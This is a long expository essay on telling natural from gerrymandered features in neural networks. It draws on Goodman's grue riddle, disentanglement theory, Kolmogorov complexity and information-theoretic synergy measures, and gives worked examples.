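# Measuring whether a neural network's features are natural or gerrymandered

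## Features in a trained network, and what makes one gerrymandered

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers a layer computes are its *activations*, and the activations for a given input form the network's *learned representation* of that input. A *feature* is a property of inputs that the representation encodes, such as the presence of a curve in an image or the language of a sentence. Engineers choose the training data and procedure but don't specify the features, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of trained networks, have to find and name them afterwards.

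Only some features match a single concept. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron (a single coordinate of the activations) responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Such a category resembles a gerrymandered electoral district, whose winding border takes in voters with little else in common. The standard philosophical example is "grue", Nelson Goodman's made-up colour word, which covers green things under one condition and blue things under another. The cases of a *natural feature* belong together, whereas only a contrived rule connects those of a *gerrymandered feature*. Judging which kind a feature is requires a *reference*, something that stays fixed while one compares features, because, as Goodman argued, even simplicity depends on the vocabulary one starts from.

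### Reading features off activations

Researchers have largely moved from looking for features in single neurons to looking for them in directions, because *polysemantic* neurons are common. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), calls a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and if changing its activation alters the model's behaviour on both. A layer with d neurons produces a list of d numbers, which we can picture as a point h in a d-dimensional space. A feature may correspond to a direction W in that space, and the projection of h onto W measures how strongly the feature is present.

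Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model, are the best-known example. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) from the AI company Anthropic, generalises this picture. If features are present with strengths x₁, x₂, … and have directions W₁, W₂, …, the activations are the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Only this step from features to activations is linear, and the features themselves may be complicated functions of the input. There can also be more features than neurons. In one experiment, the team trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all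 five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Barez and colleagues consider the linear picture a useful approximation in some settings, but list several counterexamples.

Researchers find a direction for a concept chosen in advance by training a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a feature from activations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes to Alain and Bengio, who trained them on the activations of two image classifiers to predict what each image showed. To train a probe for truth, a researcher runs a set of true and false statements through a language model and records the activations at the last word of each. The researcher then fits a logistic regression that separates the two groups and uses its weights as the direction.

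A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder E turns h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero or close to it, and a decoder D adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild h. Training minimises the average of

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h).

The squared term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The other term penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them towards zero, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Each entry of z is an *SAE latent*. For a contract written in French, an ideal SAE might have one active latent for French, one for legal language, and values close to zero for thousands of others. A person or another model then inspects the inputs on which a latent is active and writes a label for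 it.

Neither tool settles whether the features it finds are natural. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, so a different dictionary may account for the same activations. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests. Successful steering shows that the direction matters, but other structures in the same model may also encode refusal.

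### Three attempts at a definition

Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. They apply the word to neurons, directions and parts of circuits (the subnetworks behind a particular behaviour), according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also distinguishes the vehicle, the thing inside the network, from the content, what the vehicle represents. Gerrymandering is a fault in the content, whereas probes and SAEs find vehicles.

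Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and did not commit to any. The most permissive counts any function of the input as a feature, so grue qualifies as easily as green. They found this unsatisfying, first because the features they had observed seemed to be fundamental abstractions for reasoning about the data, and the same ones formed reliably in different models. Features also seemed identifiable, in that "cat" and "car" are features, whereas cat+car and cat−car look like mixtures of features "in some important sense".

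It is harder than it looks to say what that sense might be. Let s be the sum of cat and car, and let t be cat minus car. Then cat is (s + t)/2 and car is (s − t)/2, so anyone who starts from s and t can just as easily describe cat and car as the mixtures. Whatever makes cat the better feature must therefore be something other than the arithmetic.

A stricter definition would count only properties that humans can understand as features. Elhage and colleagues thought this too narrow. If AlphaFold, the protein-folding model, discovered an important chemical structure, people might not understand it at first, but it would be odd to deny that it was a feature. The stricter definition may also be too generous. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated various neurons in a network that classifies handwritten digits, then did the same for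 directions picked at random. The images for a random direction also had something recognisable in common. One such direction was described as "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke", which reads very much like a label for a gerrymandered category.

The remaining definition, which Elhage and colleagues had in mind when writing, defines features as properties for which a sufficiently large network will reliably have a dedicated neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear across sufficiently sophisticated vision models. Elhage and colleagues concede that the definition is slightly circular. It is also least helpful for features that researchers have only seen in a mixture, where a definition is most needed. Even very large models may keep many of their features in shared neurons, so applying the definition to these features depends on a larger model that nobody has trained.

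### Entropy, mutual information and exclusive-or

Several of the proposed measures of naturalness count information in bits. The *entropy* of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely cases has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads three times in four is easier to guess and has about 0.81 bits. *Mutual information* is the number of bits that one variable tells about another, or the drop in uncertainty about X once Y is known:

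I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

Here H(X | Y) is the average entropy left in X once Y is known, and H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. The mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

*Exclusive-or* (XOR) is a rule with two binary inputs whose output is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. Let the inputs Z₁ and Z₂ be independent fair coins. The output X is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so H(X) = 1 bit. If Z₁ is 0, X equals Z₂, and if Z₁ is 1, X is the opposite of Z₂. In both cases X is still a fair coin, so learning Z₁ leaves the uncertainty at 1 bit and I(Z₁; X) = 0. By symmetry, I(Z₂; X) = 0. The two inputs together determine X, so I(Z₁, Z₂; X) = 1 bit.

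Most rules are less extreme than XOR. The output of AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1, has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and either input alone provides about 0.31 of those bits. XOR is also unusual in that any two of its three variables determine the third by the same rule.

### Two colours and two times of day

Grue fits this pattern. Goodman's original condition involved a date. *Disentangled Representations via Synergy Minimization* (Ver Steeg, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2017) uses day and night instead, which makes the cases easier to count. The colour c is green or blue and the time d is day or night, with all four combinations equally likely. The variable g is *grue* for things that are green by day or blue by night, and *bleen* for those that are blue by day or green by night.

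| Colour c | Time d | g |
|---|---|---|
| green | day | grue |
| green | night | bleen |
| blue | day | bleen |
| blue | night | grue |

Write green, day and grue as 0, and blue, night and bleen as 1. Then g is the XOR of c and d.

Imagine two networks with two internal units each. One stores colour and time, (c, d), and the other stores (g, d), where g is either grue or bleen. The second network loses no information, because grue means green by day and blue by night, and bleen means blue by day and green by night. In both networks, each pair of values therefore picks out exactly one row of the table, and H(c, d) = H(g, d) = 2 bits. Taken singly, c and g each split the four cases evenly and carry 1 bit. A test that checked only whether a representation preserved the facts would give both networks a perfect score, although most people would say that one has a feature for colour and the other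 has something odd.

### Labels that fail when conditions change

The oddity matters once someone relies on the label. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for "green" only on daytime examples. Green and grue coincide by day, so a probe that detects grue scores perfectly on those examples but gets every nighttime case wrong.

Probes for truth in language models can go wrong in a similar way. Levinstein and Herrmann found that some fail on simple negations, which *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* cites as a reason to test probes outside their training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of truth and measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind.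 On cases where the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, probes for ordinary truth fell to about 0.55. The labels in these cases are themselves grue-like, since a true statement violates what the user expects and counts as a lie. A probe trained on these inverted cases scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it mostly ranked them in the wrong order.

A failed probe does not prove that the model lacks a better feature. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together, it did well on all of them. In other cases the trouble seems to lie in the representation. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements with typos, negations, unusual word order and translation, and trained fresh probes on the altered versions. For one Llama model, separation of true from false was at least 0.96 on plain statements, but it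 still declined as the wording grew less like ordinary text. More varied training data can help only when the model has a better feature that the probe missed. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that many of eight existing probes fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs, and they call for data in which truth does not always occur with the concepts that usually accompany it.

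### Naturalness, simplicity and conceptual unity

Discussions of what makes a good feature often run together naturalness, simplicity and conceptual unity, and a feature can have one without the others.

A feature is simple if it has a short description in some fixed vocabulary. "Cat face or car front" is short in English, even though it joins two unrelated things. "Dog" is even shorter, but a formula for it in terms of pixels would be extremely long.

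A feature has conceptual unity if it stands for one concept rather than a bundle of several. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts, whether or not humans have a name for it. AlphaFold's hypothetical chemical structure could have unity in this sense even if no short description fit it.

Naturalness concerns how well a feature's grouping fits the reference. Having an even number of letters is a single, simple concept, but it is useless for sorting sentences by topic. Grue is awkward to define in English, but it can be a useful grouping. Ver Steeg and colleagues imagine a people who know two species of jellyfish, a poisonous one that is grue and a harmless one that is bleen. These people could identify the poisonous species with one word, while English speakers would have to warn each other about jellyfish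 that are green by day and blue by night.

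## Goodman's argument that simplicity depends on the vocabulary

People usually object that grue is complicated, because defining it takes both a colour and a time, whereas defining green takes only a colour. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman argued that this difference depends on the vocabulary one starts with. If he was right, counting the words or symbols in a feature's definition cannot by itself show that the feature is gerrymandered.

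### The new riddle of induction

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. Goodman accepted this and raised a different problem, the *new riddle of induction*. People base their predictions on some regularities and ignore others that fit the evidence equally well, and it is hard to say what distinguishes the two.

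Goodman defines grue using some future time t. A thing examined before t is grue if it is green, and any other thing is grue if it is blue. Bleen is the reverse, so it covers blue things examined before t and green things not examined before t. No emerald has to change colour under this definition, because an emerald not examined before t is grue only if it is blue.

Suppose that every emerald examined so far has been green. Since t is still in the future, they have all been grue too. If evidence supports a generalisation simply by supplying instances of it, these emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree. But the first implies that late emeralds will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue. With a different definition, the same emeralds would support the prediction that late ones will be red, or soft.

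Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, points out that most of the argument so far was already familiar, since writers on induction had long known that a pattern can continue in many ways. The obvious response is to reject grue because its definition mentions t, and Norton thinks the novelty lies in Goodman's answer to that response. Someone whose basic words are grue and bleen has to define green as "grue if early, bleen if late", so green has the time clause and grue has none. The two sets of definitions are the same except that green is swapped with grue and blue with bleen.

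The symmetry also answers the objection that an early and a late green emerald look the same, whereas an early and a late grue emerald do not. The grue speaker can use "the same" in a sense that makes the two grue emeralds match. Norton observes that for every formal property of green, there is a corresponding property of grue.

The day-and-night version has the same symmetry but leaves out the uncertainty about the future, because everyone has already seen both days and nights. It keeps only the choice of vocabulary, which is the part of the riddle that matters for features.

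### What could break the symmetry

Norton thinks the symmetry between the green and grue descriptions undermines itself if taken far enough. If the two matched in every respect, including all the surrounding facts, they would probably be different notations for the same facts. In physics, for example, adding a constant to a gravitational potential changes the numbers but not the motion of any planet, so physicists don't ask which potential is the true one. Any real difference between green and grue must show up in some fact outside the two matching descriptions.

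He illustrates this with emeralds carved in the shape of hands. Call an emerald "reft-handed" if it is either early and right-handed or late and left-handed. Formally, "reft-handed" is as good a term as "right-handed". Gloves give a reason to prefer "right-handed", because a glove that fits an early right-handed emerald also fits a late one, whereas a glove that fits an early reft-handed emerald does not fit a late reft-handed one. The replies to Goodman differ mainly in the reason they give for preferring one vocabulary to another.

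Goodman used the history of language to choose between predicates. A predicate is well *entrenched* if people have often used it, or another word for the same things, to make predictions. Green has a long record of such use and grue has almost none, so predictions should rely on green. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) offered counterexamples to the whole theory and to parts of it. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, doubts that anyone can measure entrenchment, since it is unclear whether thousands of repetitions of a home experiment should count for more than one CERN experiment that took twenty years to prepare. He also thinks the theory gives wrong answers in clear cases. For example, an old model with many ad hoc corrections has a longer record than a simple, accurate new one, but scientists would choose the new one.

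Entrenchment is even less helpful for learned features. If AlphaFold discovered an important chemical structure that nobody had thought of, the structure would have no record of past use, so entrenchment would give no reason to prefer it to grue.

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connected the puzzle with "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds", meaning groups whose members resemble one another. Two green emeralds strike people as more alike than a green one and a blue one, even when the green and blue emeralds are both grue. Quine suggested that natural selection might explain why this sense of similarity works, since animals that grouped things badly would have made worse predictions. That makes our sense of similarity a plausible guide for colours, but a less plausible one for quarks, which our ancestors never had to sort. One could say that quarks are a natural kind because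 the best theories in physics refer to them. Scorzato objects that this is circular if natural kinds were supposed to tell us which theories to trust. He adds that natural kinds are not enough anyway, because a crude law with a long list of exceptions can be accurate but implausible even if every term in it stands for a natural kind.

David Lewis looked for the reference in the world rather than in people's habits or instincts. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he proposed that a few properties, usually thought to include mass and charge, are *perfectly natural*. Other properties are less natural the more complicated the chain of definitions needed to build them from the perfectly natural ones. On this view, a definition of green would be long, but a definition of grue would be longer, because it would have to contain definitions of both green and blue and a clause about time.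 A speaker who begins with grue and bleen can still write short definitions, but their shortness doesn't show that a property is natural, because grue and bleen are not perfectly natural themselves.

It is hard to know which properties are the right ones. A grue speaker can claim that grue is perfectly natural, and examining emeralds before t will not refute this. Length of definition also becomes a poorer guide to naturalness the further a property is from physics. "Has the mass of an electron or the charge of a proton" is short in Lewis's vocabulary, though it is a contrived disjunction, while a definition of "dog" would be enormous. Likewise, if researchers took pixels as basic in a vision model, the feature "top-left pixel bright or bottom-right pixel dark" would count as far more natural than "dog".

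### Scorzato's appeal to measurement

Scorzato's own proposal defines simplicity relative to the quantities that people can measure directly. He begins with a more general form of Goodman's trick. For a theory with any number of assumptions, one can define a new symbol, Ξ, so that the single equation Ξ = 0 expresses all of them. The theory then has only one assumption. This trick works against every definition of simplicity that considers only how a theory is written.

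He argues that the manoeuvre does not preserve measurement. He requires a single direct measurement to give a central value and a *convex* range of error, meaning that any value between two values in the range is also in the range. He adapts this requirement from Peter Gärdenfors, who proposed that natural properties in general are convex. A temperature of 20 ± 1 °C meets the requirement, but "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C" does not, although someone might get such a result by combining several measurements.

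Suppose that someone measures the colour of a green emerald at around time t. The measurement is uncertain in both wavelength and time, so it covers a rectangle on a plot of colour against time. In the grue vocabulary, the part before t is grue and the part after t is bleen, so the rectangle splits into two pieces. If a defender of grue drew one box around both pieces, it would include combinations of colour and time that the measurement had ruled out. A box small enough to exclude them would imply more precision than the instrument has.

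Scorzato accepts that grue can be measured with a colorimeter and a clock, but he counts this as an indirect measurement. A device that detected grue directly with the same precision would require new laws of electrodynamics and at least one new basic quantity. The grue theory would still need the old quantities to describe the objects that stay green past t, so it needs more basic symbols than the ordinary theory.

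Long after t, a jeweller with a tray of green emeralds can't tell which of them are grue unless somebody recorded when each was first seen. Similarly, in the running example, a photograph without a timestamp shows the colour c, but g could still have either value.

Scorzato turns these observations into a measure that he calls *epistemic complexity*. For a theory M,

C(M) = min length[P(M′)], over all M′ equivalent to M,

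where P(M′) is the list of assumptions in the formulation M′. The list has to include the quantities that M′ treats as directly measurable. Two formulations are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and also allow the same measurements with the same precision. In general Ξ = 0 fails the condition about measurement, so the minimum is no longer trivial.

This is the most precise of the replies, and Scorzato says he knows of no counterexample among the theory choices on which scientists agree. He does not claim that convexity is sufficient. Good theories also use quantities that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and a bad theory can be built entirely from convex ones. His measure also depends on what people can measure, which he regards as given by the nature of the problem. That seems reasonable for emeralds, but what can be measured in a trained network is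 more a matter of choice. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can measure much less than one with access to every activation.

### The same symmetry in two fair bits

The running example makes it possible to state Goodman's point without mentioning language. The four combinations of colour c and time d are equally likely, and each corresponds to exactly one combination of g and d, so the two pairs have the same probabilities:

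p(c = i, d = j) = p(g = i, d = j) = 1/4, for i, j = 0 or 1.

The two probability tables are the same except for their headings, so any quantity F computed from such a table satisfies F[p(c, d)] = F[p(g, d)].

This *relabelling argument* rules out all statistical measures, because entropy, mutual information, correlation and any other statistic are the same for both pairs. Ver Steeg and colleagues note that researchers often use statistical independence as a proxy for *disentangling*, which means giving each underlying factor of the data its own variable. But independence cannot distinguish colour from grue, because both are independent of time.

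There are exactly three ways to divide four cases into two pairs: green versus blue, day versus night, and grue versus bleen. Any two of these divisions are independent and together identify the case, and the third is always their XOR. A network could store c and g and compute the time of day from them. The probabilities give no basis for treating g as the composite variable and c and d as the basic ones.

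The argument applies only to quantities computed from the coordinates alone. Suppose x is the image from which a network computed its two internal values. The joint distribution of c, d and x will generally differ from that of g, d and x, because an image taken in a dark room may show d clearly and c hardly at all. A measure that uses x can therefore give the two networks different scores.

### The general case for continuous factors

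Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). A method for unsupervised disentanglement receives unlabelled data x and tries to recover the separate factors z₁, …, z_d that generated the data. The theorem assumes that there are at least two factors and that they have a joint density of the form

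p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_d),

which makes them independent. Under these conditions there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, even though every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, expresses the mixing in terms of the Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of f. All of its entries are non-zero, so a change in any one factor alters every component of f(z).

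Suppose the strengths of the features "cat" and "car" are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then (cat + car)/√2 and (cat − car)/√2 are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. This is because the cloud of points is round, so it looks the same after any rotation or reflection. For other distributions, one can stretch each feature's values until they follow a bell curve, rotate the result, and then undo the stretching.

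A method that uses only x therefore cannot identify the factors that generated the data. Suppose one process generates the data from z, and another starts from f(z), applies the inverse of f, and then continues in the same way. Both produce exactly the same data. A representation that separates the factors of one process must mix those of the other, so the method will be wrong about at least one of them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that this result holds even with an infinite amount of data.

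The theorem requires a density, so it does not apply to the example with two bits, which is only an analogue. Complete mixing is impossible with two fair bits. Any two of the three divisions above include colour or time, so at least one of the original variables remains unmixed.

The theorem also concerns arbitrary ways of generating data, whereas real data may have structure that favours one solution. Locatello and colleagues say that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, but conclude that it needs *inductive biases*, or built-in preferences for some solutions over others. The model's bias narrows the set of solutions, and it has to suit the data for those solutions to match the true factors. Locatello and colleagues ask researchers to state these biases openly. Labels for some of the factors would be another way to avoid the problem, since the theorem covers only methods that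 use no labels.

### Why Kolmogorov complexity does not settle the matter

*Kolmogorov complexity* may look like a measure of simplicity that does not depend on vocabulary. The complexity K_U(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that produces x in the programming language U. If U and V are both general-purpose languages, there is a constant k such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ k, for every x.

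This is because we can put an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of the shortest program for x in V. The result is a program in U that produces x and is longer than the original only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and neither interpreter depends on x.

A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters when the shortest programs are many millions of bits long, but it can determine which of two short concepts, such as green and grue, counts as simpler. In a small language with the basic symbols c, d and XOR, colour takes one symbol ("c") and grue takes three ("c XOR d"). If the basic symbols are g, d and XOR, grue takes one and colour takes three. Each concept's length changes by only two symbols between the languages, but that is enough to reverse their order. These languages can't express arbitrary programs, but anyone who designs a full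 programming language can also give a short name to whichever concept they prefer.

Collecting more data sometimes removes the problem. If two hypotheses make different predictions, the worse one needs a growing list of corrections, which eventually outweighs any advantage the language gave it. More data doesn't help with Goodman's emeralds before t, because the green and grue hypotheses predict the same observations until then. It never helps in the day-and-night example, because (c, d) and (g, d) both describe every case correctly. Scorzato calls the dependence on language "fatal" for using Kolmogorov complexity in the theory of knowledge. That seems too strong when the lengths differ by much more than k, but it fairly describes the choice between green and grue.

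### Choosing a reference

A measure can prefer colour to grue, then, only by bringing in something besides the two pairs of coordinates. The main proposals for measuring naturalness bring in different things:

| Measure | What counts in a feature's favour | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy | It is informative without help from other variables | The observed variables to predict |
| Agreement | Several separate sources reveal it | The observations or networks to compare |
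| Description length | It is short to state | A code or vocabulary |
| Usable information | It is easy to read off | A class of readers, such as linear probes |
| Convexity | It includes whatever lies between its cases | A geometry that defines "between" |
| Irreducibility | It does not split into simpler parts | The permitted ways of splitting it, and a set of inputs |

None of these references is correct for all purposes, as an example from Ver Steeg and colleagues illustrates. In it, a poisonous species of jellyfish is grue and a harmless species is bleen. Suppose a swimmer meets jellyfish in all four combinations of colour and time equally often and wants to know which are poisonous. A green jellyfish is poisonous by day and harmless by night, so colour alone provides 0 bits about the danger, as does time alone. The variable g provides the full 1 bit.

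If the task is instead to predict what something looks like, colour provides 1 bit and g alone provides none. Ver Steeg and colleagues point out that the grue language is awkward here, because its word for someone's blue eyes would change from bleen to grue every evening. The coordinates and their probabilities are the same in both tasks, which differ only in what is being predicted.

Changing what people can measure could have a similar effect on Scorzato's criterion. A chemical test for the jellyfish's poison would reveal g without a colorimeter or a clock. A swimmer who had only that test and a clock would have to infer the colour from both. For a network trained only to warn swimmers, g is the better feature, and a researcher who scored each unit by how well it predicts appearance would wrongly rank colour above g.

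## Synergy between variables

A network that stores g and d has all the information about colour, but recovering the colour requires reading both units. Ver Steeg and colleagues treat this as the defect of the grue vocabulary. They propose that a vocabulary is unnatural for a set of observations if its terms predict those observations only in combination. *Synergy* is the information about a target that several variables provide together but none of them provides alone. The relabelling argument does not rule out such a measure, because the target is a third variable in addition to the two coordinates.

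Researchers do not agree on a formula for synergy. The main candidates give the same scores for colour and grue, but they differ on slightly more complicated cases, and each has some flaw.

### The whole minus the sum of its parts

The simplest formula comes from neuroscience. For predictors Z₁, …, Z_m and a target X, *whole-minus-sum synergy* is

WMS(Z; X) = I(Z₁, …, Z_m; X) − Σ I(Z_j; X).

Colour, the target, is the XOR of the predictors g and d, so together they provide 1 bit about it and each alone provides 0 bits. The synergy is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, the maximum for a target with 1 bit of entropy. If the predictors are c and d instead, c alone provides the whole bit, so the synergy is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 bits.

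The scores reverse if the target is instead g, as it was for the swimmer avoiding poisonous jellyfish. The formula favours whichever vocabulary has a separate term for the target.

This formula's main fault is that it counts repeated information more than once. Suppose a network stores the colour in two units. Each unit provides 1 bit about the colour, and the two together provide only 1 bit, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1.

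A negative score shows that there is redundancy, but a score of 0 does not show that a vocabulary is free of synergy, because synergy and redundancy can cancel out. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) gives an example in which the target consists of a letter and a digit. Both predictors contain the letter. Each also contains its own digit, and the target's digit is the XOR of these two. The predictors therefore have 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, and the formula gives 0.

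### Union information and correlational importance

Griffith and Koch replace the sum of the parts with their union, which counts repeated information only once. They define the *union information* U and the synergy S as

U(Z; X) = min I_q(Z₁, …, Z_m; X), over all q with q(z_j, x) = p(z_j, x) for every j,

S(Z; X) = I(Z₁, …, Z_m; X) − U(Z; X).

Here p is the true distribution, and q can be any distribution in which each predictor has the same relation to the target as in p. Minimising over q removes the information that comes only from combinations of predictors. In the running example, g and c behave like two independent coins, and so do d and c. A distribution in which all three are independent coins therefore meets the constraints. Under it, g and d provide no information about the colour, so U = 0 and S = 1 bit. Two units that both store the colour have U = 1 bit and S = 0, which corrects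 the score of −1.

The drawback is that nobody has a general formula for the minimum. For the AND rule, Griffith and Koch could only show that the synergy of the two inputs lies between 0.270 and 0.5 bits. We can find the minimum by hand here. Both inputs have the same relation to the output, so q can make them identical without breaking any constraint. The pair then provides only as much information about the output as one input does, about 0.31 bits. U can't be lower because q preserves the information each input provides about the output. The synergy is therefore 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.5 bits.

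This calculation treats two independent inputs as copies of each other. In *A Measure of Synergy Based on Union Information*, Gomes and Figueiredo (2024) object to measures of this kind because they don't depend on the predictors' joint distribution. Their own measure builds q by assuming that the predictors are independent given the target, and gives AND a synergy of about 0.27 bits.

Ver Steeg and colleagues wanted a measure that they could compute while training a network, so they chose *correlational importance* (CI). It asks how much worse our predictions become if we ignore dependence between the predictors. Imagine a simplified decoder that treats the predictors as independent once the target has a given value. Its prediction is

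p_CI(x | z) = p(x) Π p(z_j | x) / Σ p(x′) Π p(z_j | x′),

where the sum runs over all values x′ of the target. CI is the average number of extra bits this costs compared with the true prediction:

CI(Z; X) = Σ p(x, z) log₂ [p(x | z) / p_CI(x | z)].

Neither g nor d alone gives any evidence about colour, so the decoder assigns green a probability of 50% every time. Together the two variables determine colour, so CI is 1 bit. The decoder uses only the tables that relate each predictor to the target, so CI takes far less computation than a search over all distributions.

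CI is not really a measure of synergy, though. In the AND example, the output is always 1 when both inputs are 1, but the decoder gives this a probability of only 75%. Both inputs are 1 a quarter of the time, and the decoder makes no other mistakes, so CI is ¼ log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.104 bits. That is less than the whole-minus-sum score of 0.189 bits, which is supposed to be a lower bound on synergy. Adding a copy of one input adds no information, but the decoder counts the same evidence twice, so the probability it gives rises to 90% and CI falls to 0.038 bits. Griffith and Koch also cite a case in which CI is 0.0145 bits, more than the 0.0140 bits of information the predictors have about the target in total.

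### Partial information decomposition

*Partial information decomposition* (PID), which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, tries to account for all the information at once. With two predictors, it splits the joint information into redundant information R, unique information U₁ and U₂, and synergy S:

I(Z₁, Z₂; X) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S,

I(Z₁; X) = R + U₁,

I(Z₂; X) = R + U₂.

There are three equations and four unknowns, so a formula for any one of the unknowns determines the rest. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a common choice, *minimum-mutual-information redundancy*:

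R = min{I(Z₁; X), I(Z₂; X)}.

The synergy is the joint information minus the information in the better single predictor. For colour and (g, d), this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Gomes and Figueiredo point out that this rule depends on how much information each predictor provides, not on what that information is. Suppose the target is the pair (c, d) and the predictors are c and d themselves. Each provides 1 bit, so the rule gives 1 bit of redundancy, even though colour and time are independent and each provides a different part of the answer. For the total to reach 2 bits, the rule must also give 1 bit of synergy. Griffith and Koch find the same mistake in Williams and Beer's original measure. Riedl and Rosas accept that the minimum rule may be inappropriate for non-Gaussian variables (those that do not follow a bell curve), but say that it still gives an upper bound on redundancy.

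### Scores for colour and grue

The table gives the synergy in bits according to each measure. In the last column, the PID uses minimum-mutual-information redundancy.

| Target | Predictors | Whole minus sum | Union information | CI | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | g, d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | c, d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g | c, d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g | g, d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c, if it is day 90% of the time | g, d | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
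| c, if it is always day | g, d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | two copies of c | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND of two inputs | the two inputs | 0.189 | 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.5 |
| the pair (c, d) | c, d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The measures agree on the running example. If none of the terms in a PID can be negative, two predictors can't share more information about the target than either of them has. The time of day alone provides no information about colour or about g, so the redundancy has to be 0, and the three equations then determine the synergy. Disputes about how to define redundancy therefore don't affect these scores, although they do affect AND and many other cases. CI agrees because its decoder doesn't use the time of day.

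### When the condition rarely changes

The running example assumes that day and night are equally common. Suppose instead that 90% of observations are made by day, with colour still independent of time. A grue thing is then green nine times in ten, so g alone provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the colour, and the synergy falls to 0.469 bits. In this example the synergy always equals the entropy of the time of day, because that is how much uncertainty about the colour remains once we know g. The synergy is about 0.08 bits if only 1% of observations are made at night, and 0 if none are.

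Synergy can separate green from grue only in data where the condition has already varied, whereas in his original riddle Goodman asked which predicate to use before that happens. Imagine a collection of green emeralds and blue sapphires, all examined before the switch date t. Every green stone is grue and every blue stone is bleen, so g and c are the same variable in these data. Each predicts the colour perfectly by itself, and the synergy is 0 in both vocabularies. If the collection contains only emeralds, the colour never varies and there is nothing to predict.

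For the same reason, synergy scores computed only on daytime images can't reveal that a unit detects grue. The researcher has to know or guess which condition to vary.

### What counts as an observation

Synergy also depends on how we divide the observations into variables. Suppose the target is colour and time together, the pair (c, d). Each vocabulary provides 2 bits about this target, and each of its terms provides 1 bit. The whole-minus-sum score, CI and the synergy based on union information are all 0 for both vocabularies. The minimum rule mistakenly gives 1 bit for both. None of these measures can separate the two vocabularies, because (c, d) and (g, d) are different labels for the same four cases.

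To prefer colour, we have to predict c and d separately and add the synergies. The vocabulary (c, d) then scores 0 + 0 = 0, and (g, d) scores 1 + 0 = 1. But someone who listed the observations as g and d would get the opposite result, so Goodman's problem now applies to the choice of observed variables instead of the choice of features.

That is still some progress if there is an independent reason to divide the data in a particular way. For example, Ver Steeg and colleagues predict images one pixel at a time, and the camera's sensor determines the pixels regardless of the researcher's vocabulary. The choice is less obvious inside a network. Riedl and Rosas note that the theory does not specify the parts, the target or the redundancy measure. In a language model, a part could be a neuron, a whole layer, or an attention head, which is a unit that moves information between words.

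### A Gaussian example

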